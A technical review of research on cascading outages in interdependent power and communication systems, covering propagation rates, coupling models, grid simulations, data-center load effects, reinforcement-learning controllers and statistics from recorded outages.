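Qi, Ju and Sun (2014), in *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes*, simulate a nearly one-way example on the 118-node test grid. They track two types of failure, line outages and load shedding, and divide the load shedding into units. Each line outage caused on average 0.45 further line outages and 0.42 units of load shedding, but each unit of load shedding caused only 0.0018 line outages. Counting both types raises the estimated propagation rate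 from 0.45 to 0.55, so they conclude that the grid is closer to the threshold than an analysis of lines alone would suggest.

That conclusion is doubtful. The largest eigenvalue of the paper's own matrix is about 0.45, the same as for lines alone, which is what the theory predicts when almost no damage spreads back. The figure of 0.55 is the number of failures caused by other failures divided by the total number of failures, counting all types together. Qi and colleagues prefer this estimate because it doesn't assume a Poisson distribution. But the ratio also rises when damage spreads in only one direction. In the example with 2 failures in A and 2.4 in B, it would be 0.77, although the eigenvalue is still 0.5.

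A dependency that looks one-way may be part of a longer loop. A grid might power a data center that runs a telephone network, and the grid's repair crews might need the telephones. For three systems in a ring, the condition has the same form, and failures keep growing if the product of the three cross rates exceeds the product of the three margins. If an AI deployment only receives data from the grid, there is therefore a good argument that this growth is limited, provided that nobody on the grid's side relies on the deployment indirectly.

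### When a link protects

The links discussed so far have only added failures, but grid owners connect to their neighbors partly for help. *Interdependent Risk in Interacting Infrastructure Systems* (2007) notes that interaction can raise or lower the risk in each system, and *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) shows how both can happen in one model.

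The *sandpile model* represents load as grains of sand that fall on random nodes of a network. When a node holds as many grains as it has links, it topples and sends one grain along each link, which may make its neighbors topple too. A small share of the moving grains disappears, so the sand does not build up forever.

A node with *k* links is equally likely to hold any number of grains from 0 to *k* − 1. One more grain therefore topples it with probability 1/*k*, and if it topples, it sends out *k* grains. On average, each moving grain sets exactly one more in motion, so the branching-process parameter λ is 1. The model therefore represents a system already at the critical point, where most cascades are small and a few are very large.

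Brummitt and colleagues started with two real power grids in the southeastern United States, which had 439 and 504 nodes and only eight links between them. They had no principled way to add many more links to real grids, so they also built an idealized pair of networks. Each network had 2,000 nodes, each with three internal links, and a share *p* of the nodes also had one link to the other network.

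Raising *p* from 0.0005 to 0.075, or from one linked node per network to 150, cut one network's chance of a large cascade, one that topples more than half of its nodes, by 70%. (The paper's main text gives the starting share as 0.001.) Most cascades are small, so the neighbor usually absorbed the load it received and sent little back. Beyond about 0.075, additional links raised the chance again. Load could return more easily, and each link also increased the capacity of the nodes it joined, so more load built up before anything toppled. Simulations on the two real grids agreed with the first part of this pattern, as large cascades in one grid became smaller when the number of links rose from 0 to 8 to 16.

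### Who gains from the link

The best level of connection depends on which cascades an owner wants to avoid. Small cascades, of up to 51 topplings, became steadily more common as *p* rose, so an owner who cared only about those would choose isolation. Cascades of 100 to 150 topplings were most common when *p* was around 0.05, which is close to the level that best suppresses the largest ones. Connecting two systems can therefore make small cascades more frequent in each while making the largest ones less likely than they were in isolation.

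The largest cascades across the pair of networks grew with every increase in *p*, even while each network's own large cascades were becoming rarer. To find out why, Brummitt and colleagues moved existing links across the boundary instead of adding new ones. The largest system-wide cascades then hardly grew, so the cause was mainly the extra load that new links allow. In practice, companies usually build new connections without removing old ones, often to carry more load. An operator could truthfully report that connecting had reduced its own worst case, even though the worst case for the whole system had become worse.

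Unequal networks also have different optimal levels of connection. When one network had three internal links per node and the other four, the first did best with *p* at about 0.05 and the second at about 0.3. The better-connected network holds more load, and the cascades it passed to its neighbor were on average 25% larger than those it received. Brummitt and colleagues suggest that this could lead to an arms race for capacity. The two real grids also carry different loads, and any level of connection would leave at least one of them with more or fewer links than is best for it.

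Zhuang, Arenas and Yağan (2017), in *Cascading failures in interdependent systems under a flow redistribution model*, reached a similar result with a different mechanism. When a line fails in their model, a fixed share of its load goes to the other network and the rest stays in its own. Each network then divides the load it receives equally among its working lines. In one case with two identical networks, a network could lose the most lines without causing further failures when about 53% of each failed line's load went to the other network.

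Here too, coupled networks survived some combinations of faults that would have destroyed one of them alone, but other combinations destroyed both when one would have survived without the coupling. In another test, every line had spare capacity equal to 60% of its load, and a little over a third of each failed line's load moved to the other network. The fault hit only network A. When it removed less than 2.87% of A's lines, B lost none, although A was already suffering cascades. At 3.14%, both networks collapsed completely. A monitoring system that counted failed lines in B would have shown no damage until shortly before the collapse.

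### Diverting a burden or adding a need

The sandpile result is consistent with the two-system threshold, even though stronger cross rates only made things worse in the threshold example. There, *a* and *b* stayed at 0.5 while *c* and *d* rose. In the sandpile, a link to the neighbor diverts some of the propagation that would have stayed inside, so *a* and *b* fall as *c* and *d* rise. For the idealized pair, one toppling directly topples an average of 1 − *p*/4 nodes in the same network and *p*/4 in the other. Both *cd* and (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) then equal (*p*/4)², so the pair stays exactly at the threshold for any *p*.

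The same trade occurs below the threshold. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.5 and a link diverts 0.2 of each to the other system, so that *a* and *b* fall to 0.3 while *c* and *d* rise to 0.2. One failure in A then leads to an average of 1.56 failures in A and 0.44 in B, the same total of 2 as without the link. A also receives an average of 0.44 failures from each failure that starts in B, so if faults start equally often in both systems, A's long-run average doesn't change. The benefit that Brummitt and colleagues found is in how failures are distributed, with more small cascades in each network and fewer large ones.

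A link moves two identical systems further below the threshold only if *a* falls by more than *c* rises. If *a* falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and *c* rises from 0 to 0.1, the expected total drops from 2 to 1.67. If *c* rises to 0.3 instead, the total increases to 2.5, even though each system looks safer when tested alone.

An AI controller could change both kinds of rate. It might lower *a* by shifting power away from strained lines. But if the grid can no longer run without the controller, every controller outage causes failures in the grid, and *d* rises. A utility would see the first effect in its daily operations, but might not see the second until the controller failed. Korkali, Veneman and Tivnan (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, found both outcomes in models closer to the physics of a grid. The harm occurred in an extreme design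 where communication failures immediately caused grid failures.

### Independence, distance and changing rates

The analysis so far treats failures as independent, so that two failures cause twice as many others as one. Dobson and colleagues call this a plausible approximation when a system has many parts and separate chains of failures do not interact. It is a poor one when two failures push load onto the same line, which could have survived either alone. It also becomes less accurate as a cascade uses up the parts that can still fail, so "no limit" in the model cannot mean infinite damage. Real cascades usually stop before a whole grid is dark, perhaps because load shedding relieves the stress or because part of the grid separates successfully. Dobson and colleagues say they do not know how to model this stage accurately. Past the threshold, therefore, any limit on the damage has to come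 from something other than the two systems' own stability.

The sandpile also moves load only between neighbors and ignores the physical laws that govern electric current. Real overloads can jump to distant lines, so *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph that is not* (2015) maps which outages tend to follow which instead of relying on the grid's layout. The model of Zhuang and colleagues shares load equally among all lines. It and the sandpile both favor an intermediate level of coupling despite their different rules, which makes the general pattern more credible but doesn't justify applying 0.075 or 53% to an actual grid.

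A claimed limit depends most on the assumption that the rates stay constant. *Thresholds and Complex Dynamics of Interdependent Cascading Infrastructure Systems* (Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2014) studies two networks in which a broken part endangers its counterpart in the other network until it is repaired. In one calculation, the chance of passing on a failure was 1 in 2,000 per time step, but the chance of repair was only 1 in 1,000. A part therefore stayed broken for about 1,000 steps and caused about half a failure in the other network on average, a cross rate of 0.5. The internal rate needed to keep a lasting share of both networks broken fell from 1 to about 0.5, as the two-system formula predicts.

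The formula works here only if *c* and *d* include every failure that a broken part causes before its repair. Most of those failures come late, so an engineer who measured the propagation rate in the first few steps would underestimate it, and would see the measured rate rise as the cascade continued. With stronger coupling, the number of failing parts in some calculations fell almost to zero before rising again. Faster repair would lower the cross rates without changing the link, so a claim that a coupling is weak should include how long outages last.

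Rates also vary from day to day. Suppose λ is 0.3 on mild days and 0.9 on hot ones, and the two are equally common. The average λ is 0.6, which suggests an expected total of 2.5 failures. But the expected totals are 1.4 on mild days and 10 on hot ones, which average 5.7. If λ on hot days rose to 1.1, the average λ would be only 0.7, but cascades on half of all days would have no limit in the model. *Noise can lead to exponential epidemic spreading despite R₀ below one* (2021) describes a similar effect for diseases, where fluctuating rates can produce growth even though each case causes fewer than one other on average. Engineers can estimate λ from recorded outages, but an estimate made mostly on mild days would be little help in judging whether a limit holds on a hot one.

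## Simulations of real power grids

Large cascades on hot days are too rare to supply much data, so engineers also simulate real grids and make parts of them fail thousands of times under different conditions. They can test failures that nobody would risk on a working grid, such as losing a hundred substations at once. But a simulation includes only the kinds of failure that engineers programmed into it, so a simulated cascade may stay small because the grid is sturdy or because the model lacks the mechanism that would have spread it.

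### How a cascade simulation works

Most of these simulations repeat the same few steps:

1. Start from a grid with known lines, generators and demand, and remove one or more lines or nodes. A node is usually a substation.
2. Recalculate the power flow on every remaining line.
3. Disconnect overloaded lines.
4. If the grid has split into islands, balance supply and demand on each one.
5. Return to step 2 until no line is overloaded, then add up the demand that went unserved.

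Step 2 usually relies on a simplification that engineers call *DC power flow*, although it describes an alternating-current grid. The voltage at every node rises and falls in a cycle, and the node's angle, θ, measures how far its cycle runs ahead of or behind the others. The power on a line between nodes 1 and 2 is then

(θ₁ − θ₂)/*x*,

where *x* is the line's reactance, the main part of its impedance. Suppose a direct line with a reactance of 1 and a detour with a reactance of 2 connect a power station to a city that draws 90 units. Both routes have the same angle difference, so the direct line carries 60 units and the detour 30. If the direct line fails, the angle difference triples and the detour carries all 90. In a large grid one failure shifts every angle a little, which is how it can overload a line hundreds of miles away.

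The rules for step 3 vary. *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks* (Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay, 2014) typically lets a line carry up to 1.2 times its ordinary flow and disconnects it as soon as it exceeds that. Other models let a slight overload last longer than a severe one, or track the temperature of each line. For step 4, *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010) first lets the generators on an island change their output by up to 10%. If that is not enough, the simulation shuts down the smallest generators until demand exceeds supply, then cuts demand to match.

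### What the models leave out

The fuller equation for the power on a line, still ignoring resistance, is

*V*₁*V*₂ sin(θ₁ − θ₂)/*x*,

where *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the voltages at its ends. DC power flow fixes both voltages at their normal level and replaces the sine with the angle itself. At an angle difference of 30 degrees this overstates the flow by about 5%, and at 60 degrees by about 21%. At 90 degrees a real line reaches the most it can carry, but the simplified line has no such maximum. The errors are therefore largest when the grid is under strain. Korkali and colleagues warn that the method becomes particularly inaccurate for very large cascades, so they prefer to count how often at least half of the grid survives instead of averaging the damage.

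These models hold voltages constant, so they cannot reproduce the second loss of demand in Virginia, which high voltage caused. *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems* (2026) simulates overloads across many future conditions in Europe, but notes that the grid split in the 2025 Iberian blackout came mainly from voltage problems.

*The Iberian Blackout* (2025) offers a check for cascades of this kind. For each protected element still connected, the check adds up the voltage rises that a set of disconnections would cause there and compares the total with the element's remaining margin. If the total is below the margin at every element, no further element disconnects. The check is conservative, provided that the separate effects are additive, because the sum overstates the danger when the rises peak at different times.

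Hines and his coauthors write that a perfect model would also need to include the motion of the generators, the action of every relay, and the behavior of operators under stress. Every existing model simplifies some of these. Leaving out operators can bias the result either way, since an operator may stop a cascade or make it worse.

### The shape of a grid and the size of a blackout

The original percolation model only works out which nodes remain connected, which is much quicker than calculating flows. To see how much this simplification misses, Hines and colleagues simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern US grid, each with 336 to 1,473 nodes. For the random failures, they drew 20 sets of ten nodes in each area and removed the nodes one after another. They compared the size of the blackout with *connectivity loss*, the average share of generators that a node can no longer reach through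 working lines.

The correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size was 0.477 across all simulations, including some in which the nodes were not chosen at random, and only 0.210 for random failures. A straight-line fit on connectivity loss would therefore explain about 23% of the variation in blackout size in the first case and 4% in the second (the squares of the correlations). The two measures did show similar trends when averaged over many runs. But many disturbances that cut off less than 10% of the generator connections still produced very large blackouts, and connectivity loss roughly predicted only the minimum size.

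That makes it nearly useless for bounding a worst case, which requires a maximum. A utility's map might show that losing one AI-controlled substation leaves every other substation connected to a generator, but it would not show whether the remaining lines could carry the power. The study compares one model with another, not with real blackouts, so the exact correlations matter less than the fact that they are low.

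### When a communication network helps

Korkali and colleagues made a similar comparison for coupled systems. They built a communication network for a model of the Polish grid, which has 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links, by copying the grid's layout and randomly rewiring 10% of the links. They then coupled a share *q* of the grid's nodes to the communication nodes in the same places. In the main test, a random 5% of nodes, about 119, failed at the start. They ran 1,000 such disturbances for each estimate of how often half of the system survived.

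They ran this test with four sets of rules. The first depends only on the shape of the networks. The other three calculate power flows and include a control center that uses the communication network to protect the grid. Once a minute, the center collects measurements from the nodes it can reach and calculates the smallest cuts in supply and demand that would relieve overloaded lines.

| Model | When a power node fails or sheds load | When a node loses communications | Effect of more coupling |
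|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | Its communication partner fails with it | Its power partner fails with it | Harmful |
| Ideal smart grid | Communications continue on backup power | It runs without central control | Helpful |
| Non-ideal smart grid | Communications may fail, with a probability equal to the share of local load shed | It runs without central control | Helpful |
| Vulnerable smart grid | As in the non-ideal model | Its generators and customers disconnect at once | Harmful |

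In the shape-only model, every increase in coupling made it less likely that more than half of the nodes would stay connected, as percolation theory would suggest. In the ideal and non-ideal models, every increase helped, up to the point where all nodes were coupled. The benefit in the non-ideal model appeared in four artificial networks with different layouts as well as in the Polish grid. Coupling was harmful in the vulnerable model, although the average load served fell only slightly.

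The non-ideal and vulnerable models both contain an interdependency and differ in only one rule. When a substation loses its link, it keeps supplying power in the non-ideal model but stops in the vulnerable model. The number of links between two systems is therefore not enough to determine whether coupling helps or harms, because the effect depends on what a component does when it loses the support it relies on.

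Engineers can check the same thing for an AI controller by disconnecting it in a test and seeing whether the equipment holds its last setting, switches to local control or shuts down. A safe stop that halts the AI system but leaves the equipment running resembles the non-ideal model, while one that also disconnects the equipment follows the vulnerable rule.

Two features of the experiment favor coupling. When *q* is zero, nobody sheds load to relieve overloaded lines, so some of the benefit comes from having any coordinated control at all, which real operators already have. The control center also always reads true measurements and calculates the best response to them. The study is good evidence that losing a useful controller need not be dangerous, but it does not test what happens when a controller sends a harmful command.

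Korkali and colleagues consider the vulnerable model extreme, because industry standards aim to prevent such direct failures. Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay nevertheless use nearly the same rule for a grid under stress, reasoning that generators and lines without remote control may then trip. In their tests on random networks of 500 nodes each, ordinary load shedding could not save the system from any initial failure larger than 10% of the network, because cutting off customers also cut power to the communication equipment that controlled the generators.

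Parandehgheibi and colleagues proposed shedding load while always keeping the surviving communication nodes supplied. In their test of ordinary shedding, all the communication equipment together used only one ten-thousandth of the grid's load. Their rule stopped the cascade in a single stage and, in many scenarios, kept nearly as much load supplied as was possible. They optimistically assume that local protective equipment does not react to the sudden cuts. Still, the result shows that even a badly designed dependency can be protected with little extra load shedding, if someone has identified it beforehand.

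### How rare cascades are

On a grid that satisfies the N-1 rule, most small failures cause no further outages. Hines, Dobson and Rezaei (2015), in *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph*, removed every pair of the 2,896 lines and transformers in a model of the Polish grid. Of the 4,191,960 pairs, only 3,170 caused any further outage, or about one in 1,300. A test of 500 random pairs would have a 69% chance of finding no cascade. Once a cascade had begun, however, further outages became much more likely. Most components caused no further outages when they failed, while a few caused many, so a single average propagation rate obscures large differences between components.

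Those runs all began from one pattern of demand. Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017), in *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids*, ran similar simulations of the grid of the United States and southern Canada, which has more than 100,000 transmission lines. They used 46 snapshots of the grid from 2008 to 2013, covering different seasons and levels of demand. In each run they removed three lines at random, usually within one region of the large eastern grid but anywhere in the Texas and western ones. The remaining lines then heated up according to the power they carried, and failed if they overheated.

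Only 10.8% of links (counting all parallel lines between two places as one link) ever failed through overload. Other links went dead because failures elsewhere had cut them off, which was 3.77 times as common as overload failure. A fifth of the links that overloaded accounted for about 85% of all overload failures.

An even smaller share of lines was at risk at any one time. Yang and colleagues call a line vulnerable if it overloads in more than one in 2,000 simulated events, with enough runs that chance is unlikely to explain the result. In an average Texas snapshot, 48 of 7,637 lines (about 0.6%) met this test.

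If most lines never overload, an engineer may be able to show that a particular AI deployment cannot push any of the vulnerable ones past its limit, which would help support some claims of a bounded worst case. But the set of vulnerable lines changes with conditions. Many lines were vulnerable in more than one snapshot, though few were vulnerable in all of them. Yang and colleagues also found that the same disturbance could do no damage under one condition and start a large cascade under another. Average cascade size varied between conditions by a factor of ten to a hundred. In one run, three initial failures led to a total of 254.

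Any limit therefore needs rechecking when the grid changes, because even strengthening the vulnerable lines can make others vulnerable. The snapshots are also more than a decade old and predate the largest AI data centers.

Unlike most simulations of this kind, the model has passed a test against real outage data. Its distribution of cascade sizes matched outage records from the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the transmission network in the Pacific Northwest, and its largest cascades were consistent with industry records. However, matching the sizes of cascades doesn't show that the model correctly predicts which lines fail, and overloading is the only cause of failure it includes.

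The same team tested whether lines fail independently, as simple estimates of cascade size assume. In *Vulnerability and co-susceptibility determine the size of network cascades* (Yang, Nishikawa and Motter, 2017), they simulated 5,000 cascades for each of 24 Texas snapshots and found groups of lines that tended to fail together. The variance of cascade size was between 1.2 and nearly 40 times what independent failures would produce. At the upper end, assuming independence understated the typical spread around the average by a factor of about six. The groups were generally larger at peak demand, so the assumption is most misleading when the grid has the smallest safety margin.

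### Sudden loss of data center demand

AI adds new kinds of disturbance to these models. The most obvious is a sudden loss of demand like the one in Virginia. *When Gigawatts of Computational Load Disappear* (Chertkov, 2026) examines a simplified version on a standard 39-node model based on the New England grid. A 2,724.5-megawatt (MW) block of demand disappears, and generators elsewhere cut their output by the same amount at the same instant.

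Even with supply and demand in balance, power must now take different routes, so the angles between nodes change. Generators are heavy rotating machines, so they can swing past their new positions before settling. Chertkov calculates the energy the disturbance releases and compares it with the least energy that could push the angle difference on any line to 90 degrees. If the released energy is smaller, the grid is certain to settle without any line reaching 90 degrees.

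The calculation guaranteed safety for a loss of up to 2,035 MW when generators across the grid shared the reduction, but only up to 991 MW when a single distant generator site made all of it. Both figures fall short of the full block, but the grid can still be stable without a guarantee. In a direct simulation, it stayed within 90 degrees for the loss of the full block when generators shared the reduction, but only up to 2,313 MW when one site made all of it.

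A conventional check tests whether the grid has a stable state to end up in, and it found one in every case. It missed the difference because the danger arose before the grid reached that state. These figures describe a deliberately strained grid and are not forecasts for New England. The model is also optimistic, since real generators take time to respond, and Chertkov leaves out voltage, protective relays and further outages.

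Reconnecting a data center can also disrupt the grid. In *Dynamic Load Model for Data Centers with Pattern-Consistent Calibration*, Lu, Xiao and Weng (2026) placed ten data centers at random on a 39-node grid and simulated a fault that lasted a tenth of a second. When the fault was far away, all ten stayed connected. In another run, one data center disconnected, the grid's frequency rose and recovered, and the data center reconnected safely. In a third run, a data center lowered the voltage when it reconnected, causing a second, more sensitive one to disconnect. The first data center's safe stop had worked as its designers intended, both when it disconnected and when it reconnected.

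Lu and colleagues tested their model of data center demand in 100 matched trials against a reference that replayed recorded workloads and cooling loads. Their model came closer to the reference than two alternatives did. But every version, including the reference, used the same rules for disconnecting and reconnecting, so the trials tested the model of ordinary demand but not the protective behavior that caused the trouble.

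*Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reviewed 160 documents on how data centers and other large computing loads behave on the grid. It found no model of a particular data center that had been fixed in advance and then shown to predict a new, measured disturbance. Two studies had compared a standard model with real events, and both reported a mismatch. Adjusting the model to each event reduced the error, but nobody tested the adjusted model on another event.

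Some data centers count voltage dips and disconnect from the grid after a certain number, and owners change such settings, so a model can go out of date without anyone at the utility knowing. Cheerla and Yogarathnam also point out that checking sites one at a time cannot reveal a cascade in which one site's disconnection causes another's. One reviewer classified all the documents, so the exact counts are open to dispute, but classification errors are unlikely to account for the lack of successful predictions. At present, a simulation of this kind can show that a chain of disconnections is possible, but it cannot establish a maximum number of megawatts that will ever disconnect.

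Coordinating the devices that support a grid's voltage could reduce the losses. *Reducing Data-Center Load Transfers with Ride-Through-Aware Voltage Control* (2026) simulated this approach on a 14-node grid, where it kept the average disconnection rate near 15% when enough devices were available.

Data centers can also worsen an ordinary shortage while staying connected. *Evaluating Grid Resilience in the Era of Ever-Increasing Data Centers* (2026) replaced a conventional load on a 30-node grid with a data center that used the same energy. With both generators and lines at reduced capacity, 3.2 megawatt-hours of demand went unserved. When the data center's capacity grew to the higher of two levels, the shortfall rose to 22.9 megawatt-hours, about seven times as much.

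### Swings from AI training

Training a large AI model can disturb the grid even when nothing fails. Thousands of processors calculate together, pause to exchange results, and start again, so the power they draw rises and falls about once a second. In *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, Ko and Zhu (2025) added seven data centers of 1 gigawatt (GW) each to a 179-node model of the western US grid, where the centers made up 11.5% of demand. They treated 80% of each site's demand as steady and let the rest fluctuate. That part fell by an average of 30% when the training processors paused.

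The frequency at the worst-affected generator swung by about 0.2 hertz (Hz) from top to bottom. When Ko and Zhu halved the generators' inertia (their resistance to changes in speed), the swings exceeded 0.4 Hz. When they also tripled the size of the data centers, the swings reached about 0.5 Hz. A grid has natural rhythms, and one of them was close to the rhythm of the training jobs. Replacing seven conventional generators with renewable ones removed that rhythm, so the swings were smaller than in the original case even though the inertia was lower still.

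Ko and Zhu's study is stronger evidence for the mechanism than for the exact sizes of these swings. They found that the baseline grid model already had unstable oscillations near 0.85, 1.06 and 1.44 Hz, and a grid like that would amplify many kinds of disturbance.

Concentrating the same 7 GW in three larger sites made the swings worse, possibly because independent fluctuations cancel out less across fewer sites. If seven equal sites fluctuate independently, their combined swing is typically √7, or about 2.6, times that of one site. For three independent sites, each 2.33 times as large, the combined swing is about 4.0 times that of one original site. If a shared scheduler kept all seven original sites in step, it would be 7 times. Every site would still be within its own power limit, so limiting each site's power wouldn't prevent this larger combined swing.

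In another set of simulations, *Operational Risks in Grid Integration of Large Data Center Loads* (2025) modeled data centers that drew between 35% and 37% of total demand. The grid collapsed in a test that increased their fluctuations to 1.6 times the original size. Rapid changes in demand made the grid's frequency erratic, while slow ramps set off slow oscillations across the system. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) proposes a check that a utility could use to look for such problems before a job starts. It relies on the fact that the training schedule sets the frequency of the swings in demand.

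### Grids that depend on computing in return

Data centers can disturb the grid, but they could also help it by slowing their work when electricity is short. *A Dynamic Model and Stability Analysis of a Grid-Interactive Data Center* (Natarajan, Zhou and Cavraro, 2026) models a data center that adjusts its power use to both the grid's frequency and its own backlog of work. These signals can conflict, because the data center should compute less when the frequency is low but more when its backlog is long. A companion paper, *Modeling and Stability of Power Systems With Coupled Data Center and Grid Dynamics* (2026), extends the model to several data centers on one transmission network. If a grid came to rely on this help, it and the data centers would be interdependent, and its operators would need to know what happens when data centers keep working through a backlog despite a low frequency.

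Not every coupled simulation ends in a runaway cascade. *Data-Calibrated Climate Outage Stress Testing for Joint Power-Communication Networks* (2026) used records of real outages to set the initial damage in four scenarios. Communication failures grew roughly in proportion to the damaged area, and the main communication network did not collapse. In this model, equipment at a substation depends on a server at the same substation, so, as with the percolation models, the finding might not apply to dependencies over longer distances.

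Spare capacity at another site helps less if both sites depend on the same power supply. *SPARC* (2026) studied the sites where internet networks exchange traffic and found that traffic from a failed site moves mostly to nearby sites, often on the same grid. A blackout that outlasts the backup power could therefore disable both the original site and its replacement.

### AI systems that control a simulated grid

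Researchers have also let AI systems run simulated grids. In *reinforcement learning*, a controller tries actions and learns from the results. Many of these experiments use the simulator Grid2Op, where the controller tries to prevent a blackout for as long as possible while supply and demand change.

*RL2Grid* (2025) compares standard learning methods on grids of different sizes. When the controllers could only adjust the output of generators, their average survival rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.25, where 1 means lasting the whole test. They did better on a small grid when they could reconfigure substations instead. One method scored 0.74 on a 14-node grid, and 0.99 with the help of a hand-written rule. On one 118-node grid, the same method scored only 0.04, or 0.28 with its best rule, so success on a small grid may not carry over to a larger one. The tests used basic methods from early 2025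 and don't show what a current AI system could do.

The simulator also excludes some of the failures that matter most for a claimed limit. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio et al., 2025) explains that Grid2Op allows a controller to change only one substation at each time step, because simultaneous changes could interact unpredictably and destabilize the grid. This is a sensible safeguard for one controller, but if two neighboring utilities each deployed a controller that had passed this test, both could act at once, which the test would not have covered.

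## Statistics from recorded outages

Unlike simulations, utilities' outage records include every way a real grid failed, even ways nobody has modeled. But they seldom show why one failure followed another, and they contain no examples of anything worse than the worst event so far.

### From a list of outages to cascades

North American utilities routinely log, to the nearest minute, when each transmission line goes out of service. In *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017) processed 14 years of these logs from the Bonneville Power Administration, starting in 1999. The logs cover 614 lines and contain 10,942 automatic (unplanned) outages.

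The logs don't record which outage led to which, so Dobson and colleagues group outages by timing alone. An outage begins a new cascade if it starts at least an hour after the previous outage started. Within a cascade, an outage begins a new generation if it starts more than a minute after the previous one. They chose an hour because operators usually finish responding within that time, and a minute because automatic protection acts in less than a minute. Suppose two lines fail at 2:00, one at 2:10, one at 2:40 and one at 4:00. The first four outages form a cascade of three generations, and the fifth starts a new cascade.

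These rules produce 6,687 cascades, 84% of which have only one generation and so never spread. Dobson and colleagues include these because excluding them would make the grid look more fragile than it is. The propagation rate, which is the number of outages after the first generation divided by the total number of outages, is 0.28.

| Lines out of service | Share of events at the start | Share after cascading |
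|---|---|---|
| More than 1 | 12% | 26% |
| More than 3 | 1.5% | 6.6% |
| More than 5 | 0.2% | 2.7% |

Cascading roughly doubles the chance of losing more than one line, but it multiplies the chance of losing more than five by about 13.

The first column of percentages shows that about 8.4% of events began with two lines failing almost simultaneously, whereas independent failures would produce such pairs at most 0.2% of the time. In 55% of the pairs, the two lines met at one substation, compared with 2% of pairs drawn at random. Dobson and colleagues suspect that some substations disconnect two lines in response to certain faults. An engineer who assumes that events start with the loss of one line would be wrong for one event in eight.

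Cascades also spread to distant lines. *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2016) located the same outages on a map of the network. When a cascade moved from one generation to the next, it reached a neighboring line 17% of the time, hit the same line again 23% of the time, and reached lines farther away the other 60% of the time. Half of all steps covered more than 100 miles of line. *A Markovian influence graph formed from utility line outage data* (Zhou, Dobson and colleagues, 2019) lists shifted power flows, automatic grid protection schemes, and bad weather among the causes of long-range spread. A utility that checked only the lines next to an AI-controlled substation would miss most of the places where a cascade might go next.

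### Later generations spread faster

With a propagation rate of 0.28, the branching-process formula gives an average total of 1/(1 − 0.28), or about 1.4 outages for each initial one. If an AI system wrongly disconnected a line, the grid would therefore lose little else on average. However, this calculation uses a single propagation rate, and the actual rate changes as a cascade goes on.

*Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events* (Dobson and Carreras, 2010) calculates the rate for each generation separately, using ten years of records from a North American utility. The 6,254 outages in the first generation led to 1,143 in the second, a rate of 0.18. The next three rates were 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68. Later rates are noisy but seem to level off near 0.75. The overall average was 0.29 because 71% of all outages were in the first generation. At a rate of 0.75, each outage leads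 to an average of four outages, including itself. The longest cascade in these records ran for 110 generations.

The rising rate makes long cascades far more common than the average suggests. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, counted generations in the Bonneville records and fitted a curve to the counts. By that curve, 0.5% of cascades last ten generations or more. If the rate had stayed at 0.28, the share would have been at most 1.18 × 0.28⁹, or about one in 80,000, where 1.18 is the average number of outages in the first generation. A constant rate therefore gets the average total right but underestimates the share of these long cascades by a factor of several hundred. The same curve implies that a cascade has about a one in six chance of continuing after its first generation and about a four in five chance after its tenth.

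Part of the rise may come from mixing calm days with stormy ones. Dispatchers gave a weather-related cause for at least one outage in 21% of the Bonneville cascades. The propagation rate was 0.55 in those cascades and 0.13 in the rest. If each group kept its own rate throughout, the calm-weather cascades would die out sooner, later generations would come mostly from storms, and the combined rate would climb from 0.22 to 0.35, 0.48 and 0.53. That resembles the first three recorded rates, but mixing can't raise the combined rate above 0.55, so something else must also contribute to the later rates of 0.68 and 0.75.

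The split by weather exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because a single weather-coded outage puts a whole cascade in the weather group, and a long cascade is more likely to contain one.

More seriously, the method cannot distinguish a cascade from a common-cause failure. If wind brings down two unrelated lines within an hour, the method counts the second failure as a consequence of the first. Dobson and colleagues estimate that such coincidences make up only 4 to 6% of outages overall, but warn that the share could be much higher in bad weather. The average line failed at a rate of 1.1 times a year outside storms and 8.1 times a year during them.

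If many of the storm outages are coincidences, then 0.28 overstates how often one failure causes another, and the rate for a lone software error on a calm day would be closer to 0.13. Almost 10% of the weather-related cascades took out more than five lines, compared with fewer than 1% of the calm-weather ones. Load mattered less, but its effect was in the direction that theory predicts. The rate was 0.36 between 3 and 8 p.m., when demand peaks, and 0.25 at other times. A utility that relies on these figures to limit what an AI controller can do should therefore specify which days the limit covers, and might give the controller less authority when a storm is approaching.

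### How large blackouts get

Most line outages cut off no customers, so the number of lines lost is only a rough guide to harm. Other researchers have measured blackouts directly, by the power, energy or customers lost. They generally find a *heavy tail*, in which very large blackouts are rare but much more common than a bell curve or an exponential curve would predict.

Researchers usually describe blackout sizes with a *power law*. Above some minimum size, the chance that a blackout exceeds size *x* is proportional to *x*^(−α), where a smaller α (alpha) means a heavier tail. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* examined 646 North American blackouts from 1984 to 2002 and found an α of 1 for the power lost. With that value, a blackout ten times as large is ten times as rare. Blackouts between 1,000 and 10,000 megawatts are then a tenth as common as those between 100 and 1,000,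 but add up to the same total loss.

Other countries show similar patterns. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) collects earlier estimates. In the same notation, these are about 0.6 for energy lost in New Zealand, 0.8 for energy lost in China and 0.7 for power lost in Norway. A study of seven years of European data found 0.7 for energy and 1.1 for power.

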